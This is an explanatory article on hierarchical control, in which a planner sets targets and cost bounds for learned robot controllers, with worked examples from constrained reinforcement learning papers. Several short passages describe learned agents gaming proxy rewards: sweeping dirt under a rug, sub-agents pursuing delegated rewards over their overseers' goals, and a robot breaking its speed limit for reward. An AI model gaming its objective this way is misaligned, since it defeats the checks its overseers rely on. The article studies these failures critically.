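# Hierarchical control in which a planner sets bounds for a learned controller

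## How a planner and a learned controller divide the work

Hierarchical control divides an automatic system into levels that act at different speeds. The simplest version has two levels. The higher level, the planner, occasionally sets a target to achieve and a bound, or limit, to respect on the way. The lower level, the controller, acts at every step, choosing movements or commands that pursue the target within the bound. A planner can be a search algorithm, a learned model or a person. A learned controller acquires its behavior by trial and error instead of following rules written by an engineer, as older machines do.

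For example, the planner for a campus parcel-delivery robot might send it to the north gate with a speed limit of 1.5 meters per second and an allowance of 20% of the battery. The controller then reads the cameras and sets the wheel speeds ten times a second. On a four-minute trip, the planner makes one decision and the controller makes 2,400. A supervisor can read and change the planner's decision before the robot leaves, but nobody could do the same for all of the controller's decisions.

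The gate is the target. The speed limit and the battery allowance are bounds, which the planner may change for the next trip within outer limits set by people. For example, if the campus bars robots from going faster than 2 meters per second, the planner can't set a speed limit above that.

Targets and bounds are often both numbers, but missing a target is a different failure from breaking a bound. A robot that never leaves its charging bay stays within both bounds but misses its target, because it doesn't deliver the parcel. If it reaches the gate at 3 meters per second, it has delivered the parcel, but at a speed its supervisors had ruled out.

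### The two-level scheme

Learned controllers usually come from reinforcement learning. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a program learning to act by trial and error. After each step, the program receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The delivery robot might get one point for every meter it comes closer to the gate. The program acts by a rule called the policy, which gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Training adjusts the policy to make the return, the total reward over a run, as high as possible on average.

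Two levels turn this into a loop:

- Every k steps, the planner observes the state s and picks a target g and a bound b, where b must lie inside the outer limit B.
- At every step in between, the controller draws its action from π(a | s, g, b).

Because g and b are inputs to the policy, the planner can change either without retraining the controller, at least within the range of values used in training.

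Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, described managers that set tasks for sub-managers, which set smaller tasks in turn. In the later systems covered by *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, the manager learns from the environment's reward, and the worker learns to reach the subgoals the manager sets. *S3* (2026) keeps the same structure, with a high-level policy that assigns a subgoal every c steps and a low-level policy that acts on the state and the subgoal. The methods used at each level vary more. *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied systems, lists reinforcement learning and large language models as options for the high level, and reinforcement learning and classic controllers such as model predictive control for the low level. Model predictive control computes a short sequence of actions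 from a model of the machine, carries out the first and computes again.

The number k does not have to be fixed, either. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot leaving a building, where the subtasks are going to the elevator, taking it down and walking out. The higher level chooses again only when the robot has finished the current subtask or used up the time allowed for it.

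These schemes are mostly about g. The bound b needs some mathematics of its own.

### Why a limit on the average lets single runs go wrong

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam and colleagues trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each move. The constrained version adds a cost for each move, for example 1 for every second that the robot spends among pedestrians, and a limit d. Write R for the total reward over a run, C for the total cost, and E for the average over all the runs that a policy might produce. The problem is then to find the policy that will

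maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

There can be several costs, each with a limit. The number d is a cost budget. In the two-level scheme, it can be the bound that the planner sets for the controller, either for a whole task or, if the planner divides the budget over a route, for one leg of the route.

The constraint limits only the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. Suppose the budget is 25 and, out of 100 runs, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The average cost is 10, which is within budget, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The constraint would still be met if 25 of the 100 runs had a cost of 100 and the rest had a cost of 0.

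They also measured the gap on three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25. They ran policies from five standard algorithms 100 times each, and the worst tenth of the runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Limiting only the average cost explains just part of this excess, because most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. The effect is clearer with the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, which on one task kept its mean cost at 19, under the budget, while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

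A cap on the average violation rate can allow too many violations in one context. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely contexts, A and B, and a rule that at most 5% of decisions may break a limit. A cautious plan earns 0.8 in both contexts and never breaks the limit in A, but breaks it 10% of the time in B. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and never breaks the limit. If the 5% applies to the average, the cautious plan is acceptable in both contexts, even though it breaks the limit in B at twice the stated rate. If the 5% must hold in each context, every decision in B has to be deferred, which is half of all decisions, and the mean reward drops from 0.8 to 0.55. The same problem occurred in the paper's wargame simulator, where a learner that met its average budget still broke limits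 in one scenario at almost four times the allowed rate.

The stricter reading reduces reward by 0.25 when the probabilities are known. A learner has to estimate them and can lose more. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5% of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation. A learner that is penalized or blocked whenever it comes near a risky option may never collect those trials, so it puts off the decision in both contexts and earns 0.30 with no violations. Bagci and colleagues point out that this record alone cannot distinguish the learner from one for which no acceptable plan exists. This limits what the absence of violations can show about a bound.

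Researchers have proposed several stricter limits. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the expected remaining cost after every history that can actually occur, instead of only from the start. The ordinary formula barely penalizes reckless behavior in states the robot seldom reaches, because those states add little to the overall average. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the largest cost along a run instead of the sum, which suits constraints such as speed limits, although the version its method uses is still an expectation. Tetteh and Fleming require the worst tenth of runs to stay within the budget on average.

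### Hard bounds, soft bounds and where to enforce them

Designers enforce a hard bound so that the machine carries out no action that breaks it, as long as stated assumptions hold. A soft bound is one the controller learns to respect, through a penalty or an average, but can still break. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put a level between the two, at which the system respects the limit with at least a stated probability. They class the constrained Markov decision process with the soft methods, even though the "≤ d" in its formula looks like a hard limit.

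One machine usually has both hard and soft limits. Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on inputs are typically hard, while limits on the state may be soft. The delivery robot suggests why, since a governor on the motor can cap the wheel speed whatever the policy outputs, but keeping two meters away from pedestrians depends partly on what the pedestrians do.

Designers have three places in which to enforce a bound:

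- In training, a penalty or constraint on cost shapes the policy itself.
- In the choice of targets, the planner picks only targets that it expects the controller to reach within the bound.
- In a check on each action, a safety filter compares what the controller proposes with the bound, and changes or blocks the action if it would break it.

Training is the most flexible of these places and gives the weakest assurance. The simplest method multiplies the cost by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the reward, and Achiam and colleagues found the results very sensitive to that weight. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and had to stay inside a safe zone. A weight of 1 produced policies that incurred massive costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. Their own algorithm resets the weight at each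 update and kept costs close to the limit d in their experiments, but its guarantee allows the expected cost to exceed d by an amount that grows with the size of the update.

Tightening a soft bound does not reliably turn it into a hard one. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), existing methods suit soft constraints, and when the aim is zero violations they either break the limit or do the task very badly. Tetteh and Fleming saw both failures when they tried four families of stricter constraint on a navigation task crowded with hazards. As the penalties grew, the return fell toward zero while the worst tenth of runs still used more than five times the budget. With simulated running robots under a speed limit, several methods kept even the worst runs within budget, and the robots still ran well. The difference seems to be whether runs that are both safe and successful are common enough to learn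 from. But every success was in running and every failure in navigation, so something else about the two tasks could explain it.

Even if a planner sets only safe targets, the controller may take an unsafe route to them. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a high-level policy that learns to pick subgoals in safe regions but then picks one behind an obstacle, leaving the low-level policy to find a long way around by itself. The paper's remedy is to have the planner also estimate the safety cost that will build up after it sets a subgoal and keep that estimate under a limit, which requires some information about what the controller can do.

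A safety filter is the usual way to enforce a hard bound, and the easiest to adjust, since an operator or planner can change the filter's margin without changing the policy. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give an early example in which a fixed climbing routine takes over from a robot helicopter's learned policy whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. They thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them beforehand, but they doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, note that filters derived from logical rules need some prior model of the system to recognize an unsafe action. They also count feasibility and deadlock among the open problems of hard filters. A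 set of bounds is feasible if it leaves the controller at least one permitted action. A robot that must keep two meters from people and one meter from walls may have no permitted move in a busy corridor, and even standing still may violate a bound.

### The oversight argument

AI safety researchers took an interest in this division of labor because human attention is scarce, a problem Amodei and colleagues call scalable oversight. A person might want an office-cleaning robot to do work they would be happy with after inspecting it closely for a few hours, but nobody can spend those hours on every training run. Substitutes that are quick to check, such as "no visible dirt", can lead the robot to sweep the dirt under a rug.

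"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests hierarchical reinforcement learning as one approach that, if it worked, might make oversight scale naturally. A top-level agent takes a small number of abstract actions, each lasting a long time, by delegating them to sub-agents. It gives the sub-agents its own reward signal for completing the work, so they get plenty of feedback without needing any from a person. The top-level agent can learn from infrequent feedback.

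Two years later, Le and colleagues quantified how much a hierarchy can reduce the effort of teaching a learner. Their human expert teaches by correcting the learner, and can either label every action or just inspect whether the learner completed a subtask. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, divided into ten subtasks of ten steps, and each label or inspection takes one unit of effort. Labeling a whole run takes 100 units. With the hierarchy, the expert labels the ten choices of subtask, inspects the ten results, and labels the ten actions in the one subtask that failed, for a total of 30 units. The proof behind this comparison assumes idealized learners, but the experiments also showed a reduction in expert effort. In a maze of 16 rooms with lava to avoid, the hierarchical learner approached a 100% success rate in under 1,000 episodes and needed only a fraction of the action labels that an ordinary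 learner did. In the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which takes more than 200 actions to solve, the expert had to supply a sequence of four subgoals once, along with simple detectors for them, and did not need to know how to play.

The saving depends on how little an inspection examines. In the cost model of Le and colleagues, the expert checks the final state, such as whether the robot is at the elevator, so a robot that shoved people aside to get there would pass. Bounds matter to oversight because a supervisor who sees only targets and results learns nothing about conduct in between, and has to rely on a limit that something else enforces.

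Amodei and colleagues note a related difficulty in a footnote. Sub-agents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent's actions may not serve the human's. The original feudal design practically builds this in. Under the principle that Dayan and Hinton named reward hiding, a manager must reward its sub-managers for doing what it asked, whether or not that satisfies the manager's own superior. If the delivery robot's planner rewards the controller for meters gained toward the gate, the controller may well learn to cut through the flower beds, because its reward does not reflect whether people on campus object.

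*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards each worker with its manager's advantage, a measure of how much better the manager's choice turned out than expected on average. For cooperative problems, and under the assumptions of the proof, a worker that maximizes this reward also maximizes the objective of the whole system. The proof does not address whether that objective is what the people in charge wanted.

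*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes guarantees between levels as a general rule for AI. It describes a stack of ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behavior up to law and society. A controller at each layer would guarantee its own performance in a form that the layer above can use, such as the set of states the system can reach or a probability of staying within limits. For example, if the delivery robot's controller guarantees that the robot will stay within 30 centimeters of the planned path, the planner can choose paths that clear every wall by 40 centimeters without accounting for steering any further.

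For modern AI models, this is still a research program. Perrier's worked example joins two layers, the training of a model and a score of its outputs, and gets an optimal controller for both by assuming that everything is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. Perrier anticipates the objection that real models have billions of parameters and behave nothing like this, and answers that control theory has long had methods for uncertain systems and that even rough models can yield useful safety limits. This seems fair for robots but more doubtful for language models. Another objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier replies that this threatens every kind of optimization and that robust methods can allow for attempts to game the objective. This reply is weaker, because robust methods guard against disturbances that somebody has described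 in advance. A guarantee that the robot will keep to the campus speed limit doesn't help much if the campus has set that limit too high.

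## A navigation robot with a cost budget for the whole journey

A governor on the motor can enforce a speed limit without knowing the route, but under a cost budget for a whole journey, whether the robot can take a risky stretch depends on the cost so far and what lies ahead. In CoSHRL (Constrained Search with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning), the planner alone enforces the budget, K, which a person sets. The controller learns to make short trips and to predict the cost of each, and the planner joins these trips into a route whose predicted total cost stays within K. In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) tested CoSHRL on simulated robots that cross mazes with hazardous areas.

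The controller's reward depends only on how quickly it reaches the next waypoint, not on whether it stays within K, so it may go straight through a hazard in its path. The planner keeps the robot away from hazards by choosing waypoints with lower-cost trips between them.

### Searching over short trips

The controller trains first, on trips between randomly chosen points that are close together. It receives a reward of −1 for every step, so the negative of a trip's total reward estimates the shortest distance. A separate network learns to predict the distribution of each trip's cost instead of the average, as a list of possible costs with a probability for each.

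The planner then grows a tree of possible routes outward from the start, using a modified version of a standard search method called RRT*. In each round, it:

- picks a random point near the tree;
- finds the points in the tree from which the controller could reach the new one, and rejects any link that would take the predicted cost from the start past K;
- connects the new point by whichever remaining link gives the shortest route;
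- reroutes neighboring points through the new one if that shortens their route and keeps it within K.

Whenever a branch reaches the goal, the planner saves the route and keeps looking for a shorter one. When the search ends, the controller follows the waypoints of the best route.

If K changes, the planner has to search again, but the controller needs no further training because nothing it learned depends on K. The same is true of a new starting point or destination.

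### The worst tenth of journeys

The planner has to reduce a distribution of costs to one number to compare it with K. Since a limit on the average can let individual journeys go far over budget, Lu and colleagues use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of journeys. With α = 0.1, this is the average over the worst tenth. With α = 1, it is the ordinary average, and smaller values give more cautious plans.

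Suppose one leg of a journey costs 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise costs nothing. The worst tenth of trips are the ones that cost 5, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5. Now take two such legs, independent of each other. Both go wrong with probability 0.01, for a total of 10, and exactly one goes wrong with probability 0.18, for a total of 5. The worst tenth of journeys consists of the 1% that cost 10 and another 9% that cost 5, so its mean is

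(0.01 × 10 + 0.09 × 5) / 0.1 = 5.5.

A planner that budgeted for each leg separately would reserve 5 + 5 = 10. With K = 6, it would reject a route within the limit. The waste grows with the number of legs. For ten legs of this kind, the planner would reserve 50, although the CVaR of the whole journey is about 14.2.

Separate budgets can be stricter than necessary but never too loose, because CVaR is subadditive. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that this means the risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks. Rigter also gives an example in which applying CVaR again at every step overstates the risk. A process makes two random moves, each good or bad with equal probability. The worst half of complete runs end with a cost of 2 or 4, for a mean of 3. Taking the worst half at each step assumes two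 bad moves in a row, which cost 4. CoSHRL avoids both kinds of excess caution by adding up the cost distributions first and then taking the CVaR of the total.

However, the planner combines the legs' costs by convolution, which treats them as independent. If a wet floor makes both legs in the example go wrong together, the journey costs 10 with probability 0.1 and its CVaR is 10, but the planner still calculates a CVaR of 5.5 and accepts the route with K = 6.

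The paper's formula for CVaR can also give the wrong value when costs are discrete. It averages all costs at or above a threshold, which is the smallest value that the cost exceeds with probability at most α. For continuous costs, this is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the single leg above, the threshold is 0, so the formula averages every outcome and gives 0.5 instead of 5. A correct implementation counts only enough of the outcomes at the threshold to make up the fraction α.

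### How often the robot went over budget

In the first maze with hazards, every step in a hazard cost 1, and Lu and colleagues set the budget, K, to 4, 7 and 10. The robot reached the goal in nearly all runs and exceeded these budgets in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs. In another maze, where the controller saw only first-person images, the robot exceeded budgets of 0, 4 and 8 in 2%, 4% and 5% of runs. The bound is soft because the planner rejects every route that it predicts will exceed K, but its predictions can be wrong, and nothing stops the robot on the way if its actual cost passes K.

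Two constrained learners without a hierarchy, each training a single policy for the constrained Markov decision process, reached the goal of the first maze in about 0% of runs. The length of the journey probably explains much of this failure, since even an unconstrained learner without a hierarchy succeeded in less than 20% of runs.

In a harder test, each step in a hazard had a random cost of 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and K was 10. The baseline was SoRB, an earlier planner that searches a graph of remembered states and ignores cost.

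| Planner | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Mean path length | Runs over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 7.90 | 14.67 | 47.83 | 16% |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 6.68 | 13.22 | 48.58 | 11% |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 6.47 | 12.11 | 48.60 | 7% |
| SoRB | 8.06 | 15.14 | 52.98 | 30.5% |

Each setting of α limits only the mean of its own worst share of runs. The two looser settings met their limits, with means of 8.47 for the worst nine-tenths and 9.20 for the worst half. The strictest setting did not, as its worst tenth averaged 12.11, 21% over the limit. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the network's list of possible costs, which is coarse and cuts off rare high values. A worst-tenth measure depends heavily on those values, so the predictions are probably least reliable for the outcomes that matter most to a cautious user. The simulator also drew the cost of each step separately,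 which suited the independence assumption.

Still, compared with α = 0.9, the more cautious α = 0.1 lengthened the average path by less than 2% and more than halved the share of runs that went over budget.

Lu and colleagues also prove that, as the number of sampled points grows without limit, the planner's route approaches the shortest one within the budget, and that every route it returns before then is within the budget too. The theorem has several conditions:

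- The controller's estimates of distance are exact, and "within the budget" refers to predicted cost.
- Routes close to the best one have nearly the same length and cost.
- Some of those nearby routes keep clear of obstacles and cost at most slightly more than K.

The second condition may fail when the budget is tight, because the shortest permitted route then tends to run along the edge of a hazard, where a small sideways shift can change the cost a lot. The system also relies on the controller almost always reaching the next waypoint, an assumption outside the theorem. Lu and colleagues say that the system occasionally judges a reachable point to be unreachable, which can leave the planner with no route.

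### Dividing a budget among legs or robots

CoSHRL checks only the running total cost, so it needs no limit for each leg. Other planners do set one. In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Parimi and Williams, 2025), the planner deletes every leg whose predicted cost is above a fixed cutoff, then searches for short routes through the remaining legs. A controller trained to avoid hazards follows those routes. On the hardest problems in one simulated indoor scene, ten robots had a total cost of 13.9 and succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 27.4 and 62% for a planner and controller that ignored cost.

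A cutoff on the cost of each leg does not limit the total cost of the journey. With a cutoff of 2, a route of ten legs that cost 1.9 each would pass with a total of 19, while a ten-leg route with a total of only 3 would fail if a single leg accounted for all of it.

Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, search for the best way to divide a cost budget among the parts of a journey. In their example, a robot has to leave a burning building with six rooms. The hallways are clear, but each door is locked with probability 0.1, which would force a detour. The planner minimizes the expected time to get out, subject to a limit on the expected damage from fire. It could plan the trip to each door separately if there were no limit, but the limit makes all the trips share one budget. If the planner allocates too little to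 the first trip, the robot makes a needless detour there, and if it allocates too much, a later trip has to be slower than necessary.

The method is called branch and bound. Every possible division of the budget is a point in a box with one axis for each trip. For any region of the box, the algorithm calculates two estimates of the best evacuation time:

- An optimistic estimate lets each trip use the largest share in the region but charges it only for the smallest.
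- A pessimistic estimate is the time of an actual plan that the algorithm has found within the budget.

At each step, the algorithm splits the region with the best optimistic estimate into two. It stops when the best estimates of each kind nearly agree. A trip that the robot makes only when a door is locked counts toward the budget in proportion to its probability.

Hong and Williams tried seven damage budgets, from 0.01 to 10. For each, their algorithm found a plan within the budget in at most a fifth of the time that a standard optimizer needed to find the best plan. They report that the worst of these early plans was 1.19% slower than the best, but their table lists a gap of 1.74% for a budget of 8. Tightening the budget from 10 to 0.01 added only about 2.5% to the best evacuation time. The budget limits the average damage per evacuation. One hazardous square does 50 points of damage,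 so a budget of 10 allows one such hit in every five evacuations.

Neither level learns in this system, so its designers have to supply the probabilities of every movement. The proof that the search finds the best division also requires solving every trip exactly, but the experiments used a faster approximation.

A team of robots can share a budget in the same way. Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, replace the fixed cutoff with a total that the user sets for the whole team. When they gave each robot a fixed, equal share, the planner found no successful plan at any budget, because some robots had to cross more dangerous ground than others. When the planner could move budget between robots during the search, the success rate was close to 100% for most budgets. How the planner divided the budget at the start made almost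 no difference.

The better of their two methods puts a price p on risk. Each robot looks for the path that minimizes

length + p × risk.

The planner raises the penalty on risk when the team's total risk is over budget and lowers it when the total is under. A simpler method moves spare budget from some robots to others that need more. At the tightest budgets, its success rate fell to about 75%, while the penalty method's rate fell less. Both methods can fail to find a plan when one exists. The user controls only the total, so one robot may end up taking most of the risk. To address this, Parimi and Williams suggest tightening the budget for the whole team.

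These methods divide expected costs, which add up, but CVaR is harder to divide. One popular approach gives the robot a risk level α at the start and updates it at every step, so that the policy depends only on the current state and the current level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that this approach can miss the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example with starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. To be best for all three, a policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same current level. In such cases, the controller needs more information from the planner than the current risk level.

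CoSHRL avoids this problem by keeping the whole distribution of costs, but this limits it to comparing fixed routes. Its plan therefore cannot include a rule such as "take the shortcut only if the first half went well".

### When both levels learn

CoSHRL's planner is a search algorithm. Lu and colleagues give two reasons why replacing it with a second learner would be difficult. The learned planner would have to set a budget for every leg and keep the total cost within K. The controller would also have to do as well as possible under any budget it was given, which they thought existing constrained learners could not do. The lunar robot in the next section has a controller trained to accept a range of limits.

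*Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (Pankayaraj and Varakantham, 2023) describes further difficulties. Budgets are continuous, so the planner would have to choose from infinitely many combinations of target and budget. A controller that earns reward for getting closer to its target may also learn to stop short of it to save cost. And while the controller is still learning, the same instruction from the planner produces different results at different stages of training, so what the planner has learned about the controller becomes outdated.

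Both levels can learn to divide a budget of a resource they can count. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, did this for tasks such as planning routes over several days with a limited travel allowance. Their planner picks a subgoal and then decides how much of the remaining allowance to give it. The controller acts until it finishes the subgoal or uses up its share. The total can't exceed the budget because the planner never allocates more than is left. With hazard costs, however, a robot that uses up its share in the middle of a hazard can't just stop, because every further step there adds to the cost.

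Pankayaraj and Varakantham's system, HiLiTE, gives the controller no share of the budget. The controller receives a penalty for cost along the way and a reward only when it reaches its subgoal, so it learns to get there at low cost. The planner learns to choose subgoals for which the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come stays under the limit.

The tests of HiLiTE used small maps where stepping into a pit costs 10. On a map of four rooms with a cost limit of 30, HiLiTE stayed within the limit and earned as much reward as a hierarchy with no limit, while two constrained learners without a hierarchy exceeded it. On a second map, the robot earned 5,000 for reaching the goal with a key and 1,000 for reaching it without one. The two learners without a hierarchy stayed within cost limits of 60 and 90 on this map but earned much less than HiLiTE.

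A drawback of this design is that the controller avoids cost just as strongly however large the budget is. A larger budget can change which subgoals the planner picks, but it can't make the controller take a riskier shortcut between them.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* also trains both levels without dividing the budget, and its robots are harder to control. Besides limiting the planner's estimate of future cost, the method adds a safety check to the controller's training. A learned model predicts where the controller's actions will take the robot over the next few steps. The method then picks one predicted state at random and penalizes the controller if that state looks unsafe. Checking all the predicted states worked less well, partly because errors in the model build up over longer predictions.

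In two of the test tasks, a four-legged robot moves through a maze and incurs a cost of 1 for each step spent too close to a wall. In the third, a robot arm pushes an object around a hazardous area. The last column gives the most successful learner without a hierarchy.

| Task | Cost limit | Success rate | Mean cost | Best without a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38%, at a cost of 83.6 |
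| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5%, at a cost of 154 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5%, at a cost of 54.7 |

Three of the other learners stayed within the cost limit in the C-shaped maze but never reached the goal, mainly because they stood still. The hierarchy itself seems to account for most of the difference in success, since a simpler hierarchy that penalized cost only in the planner also reached the goal in this maze in about 90% of runs. Adding the safety checks at both levels cut cost violations by 42%.

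In the C-shaped maze, at least one of the five training runs must have exceeded the cost limit of 25, although the paper describes the method as consistently meeting its budget across runs. The mean cost was 15.2 with a spread of ±17.3, but five values between 0 and 25 with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most about 13.4. The limit is also part of the planner's training, so changing it requires retraining the planner, while CoSHRL only has to repeat its search.

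## A lunar robot trained to limits set by its users

CoSHRL's planner kept the robot within its budget without giving the controller the limit, whereas the lunar robot's controller learns the limits itself. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to bring its gripper to a given position and angle in simulated lunar gravity. On a mission, a planner would supply this target and hold it fixed. In the study, the targets were random and each episode lasted ten seconds. The controller, a single neural network, sets the desired angles of all 18 joints 50 times a second, so it makes 500 decisions per target.

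Users set the bounds in physical units before training. The soft bounds include a body speed of 0.25 meters per second, a knee torque of 35 newton-meters and a deviation of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) from each leg joint's normal angle. Three others are hard: only the feet may touch anything with a force above 1 newton, the body may not tip past 90 degrees, and no foot may strike the ground with more than 150 newtons.

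### How a violation turns into lost reward

The training method, Constraints as Terminations, comes from *CaT* (2024). At every step of training, it turns violations into a probability δ of ending the episode. Suppose the body is moving at 0.35 meters per second:

- Subtracting the limit of 0.25 leaves an excess of 0.10.
- The method divides the excess by a running average of the largest recent excesses over the same limit, and caps the result at 1. If that average is 0.40, the result is 0.25.
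- It multiplies the result by a maximum probability, which is 0.25 for soft limits and 1 for hard ones. This gives 0.0625.
- It does the same for every limit and takes the largest answer as δ.

The simulated robot keeps walking, because only its reward comes to an end. The learning algorithm multiplies the reward for this step and all later ones by 1 − δ, the probability that the episode would have survived. The controller therefore learns to

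maximize E[ Σ γᵗ (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ) rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. A fifth of a second at 0.35 meters per second, or ten steps, would leave the robot with 0.9375¹⁰, or about 52%, of the reward still to come. The probability is graded because a robot whose episode ended at every violation would learn nothing about how to recover from one.

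This also makes the bound soft. Breaking a limit for one step, and so raising the remaining reward from V to V′, is worthwhile whenever (1 − δ)V′ is greater than V. Since δ is at most 0.25 for a soft limit, a one-step violation of any size is worthwhile if it raises the remaining reward by more than a third. For the small excess in the example, a gain of 7% is enough. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accordingly describe soft limits as strong preferences and expect some violations to remain after training.

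The paper also says that any violation of a hard limit removes all later reward. By its formula, this is true only if the violation is at least as large as the running average, and a violation half that size gives δ = 0.5. The hard limits act only during training, so they are still soft bounds. The paper suggests adding a certified safety filter for stronger assurance.

Users can't know the penalty for a violation in advance, because the same excess of 0.10 is penalized more heavily late in training, when large excesses have become rare. Also, δ is the largest excess, not the sum, so a robot that is already far over one limit gets no extra penalty for exceeding another by less.

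Multiplying by 1 − δ has the unwanted effect of shrinking penalties too. If the penalty for heavy power use is 2 points, a limit violation with δ = 0.25 reduces it to 1.5. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by using only positive rewards, such as a bonus for low power use.

They also raise the maximum probability for soft limits from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training, to keep the robot from settling into overcautious behavior early on. *SoloParkour* (2024) used a similar schedule so that a legged robot could discover agile movements before the limits were enforced more strictly. Both schedules make enforcement stricter without changing the limits.

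### Accuracy and violations

On easy terrain, 5,000 simulated robots had a mean error of 3.22 centimeters in position and 6.83 degrees in angle, even though they had trained on rigid ground and this ground gave way under their feet. The position error rose to about 7 centimeters on the hardest hills and 13 centimeters on crater slopes of 30 degrees. Loose soil made little difference except on steep hills, where it added about 2 centimeters.

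To see what effect the limits had, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained three more controllers with some of the limits removed. The table shows the percentage of time each controller exceeded each limit on easy, rough ground.

| Limit | All limits | No soft limits | No speed limit | No joint-deviation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0 |
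| Body speed | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Joint deviation | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |
| Stumbling | 0 | 3.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Foot slipping | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.53 | 2.75 |

The soft limits almost eliminated excess knee torque but only halved the time spent over the speed limit. The paper says the robot tracked its targets about as well with the limits as without them, though it gives no figures. Dropping a single limit mostly affected the quantity it governed, which suggests that users could change one limit without retuning the rest.

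The paper acknowledges that the percentages measure how long the robot was over a limit, not by how much. A body speed of 0.26 meters per second counts the same as a much higher speed. On the hardest hills, the time spent over the speed limit rose to 15.14%.

With all limits in place, the robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 simulated episodes on easy ground. At 95% confidence, the rate of violations on such ground in this simulator is below about 0.06% per episode. The study did not test a physical robot.

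### Why the robot broke its speed limit

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues attribute the speeding to a conflict between the speed limit and the targets. At 0.25 meters per second, the robot can cover exactly 2.5 meters in ten seconds, which is the distance to the farthest targets ahead. A robot that never broke the limit would fail to reach those targets. They think the method is right to put the task above the limit when the alternative is failure.

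The conflict can explain only some of the speeding. The targets were spread evenly over an area reaching 2.5 meters ahead and 1 meter to either side, and the body earns its full reward for position once it is within 0.3 meters of the target. Only about one target in ten was far enough away to need more than eight seconds of walking at the limit. Even if the robot had sped throughout all of those episodes, they would make up less than 10% of the total time, and it sped for 11.58%. It must therefore also have sped on trips it could have made within the limit with at least two seconds to spare. This is probably because the robot earns reward for every moment it spends at the target, so arriving early earns more reward at any distance. Brief surges within each stride may also contribute.

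Another objection is that nobody approved the trade-off. The designers classed the speed limit as soft, so they accepted that it might sometimes be exceeded, but nobody chose a rate of 11.58%. That rate resulted from the reward weights, the 25% maximum and the running averages, which a user who writes down "0.25 meters per second" doesn't see. *SB-TRPO* objects more broadly to any cost limit above zero, because such a limit encodes an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk and engineers may end up setting it by how much violation the learner needs to make progress.

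Unlike the trained controller, a planner could settle the conflict openly by allowing 15 seconds for distant targets, declining them, or asking a person to raise the speed limit for one trip.

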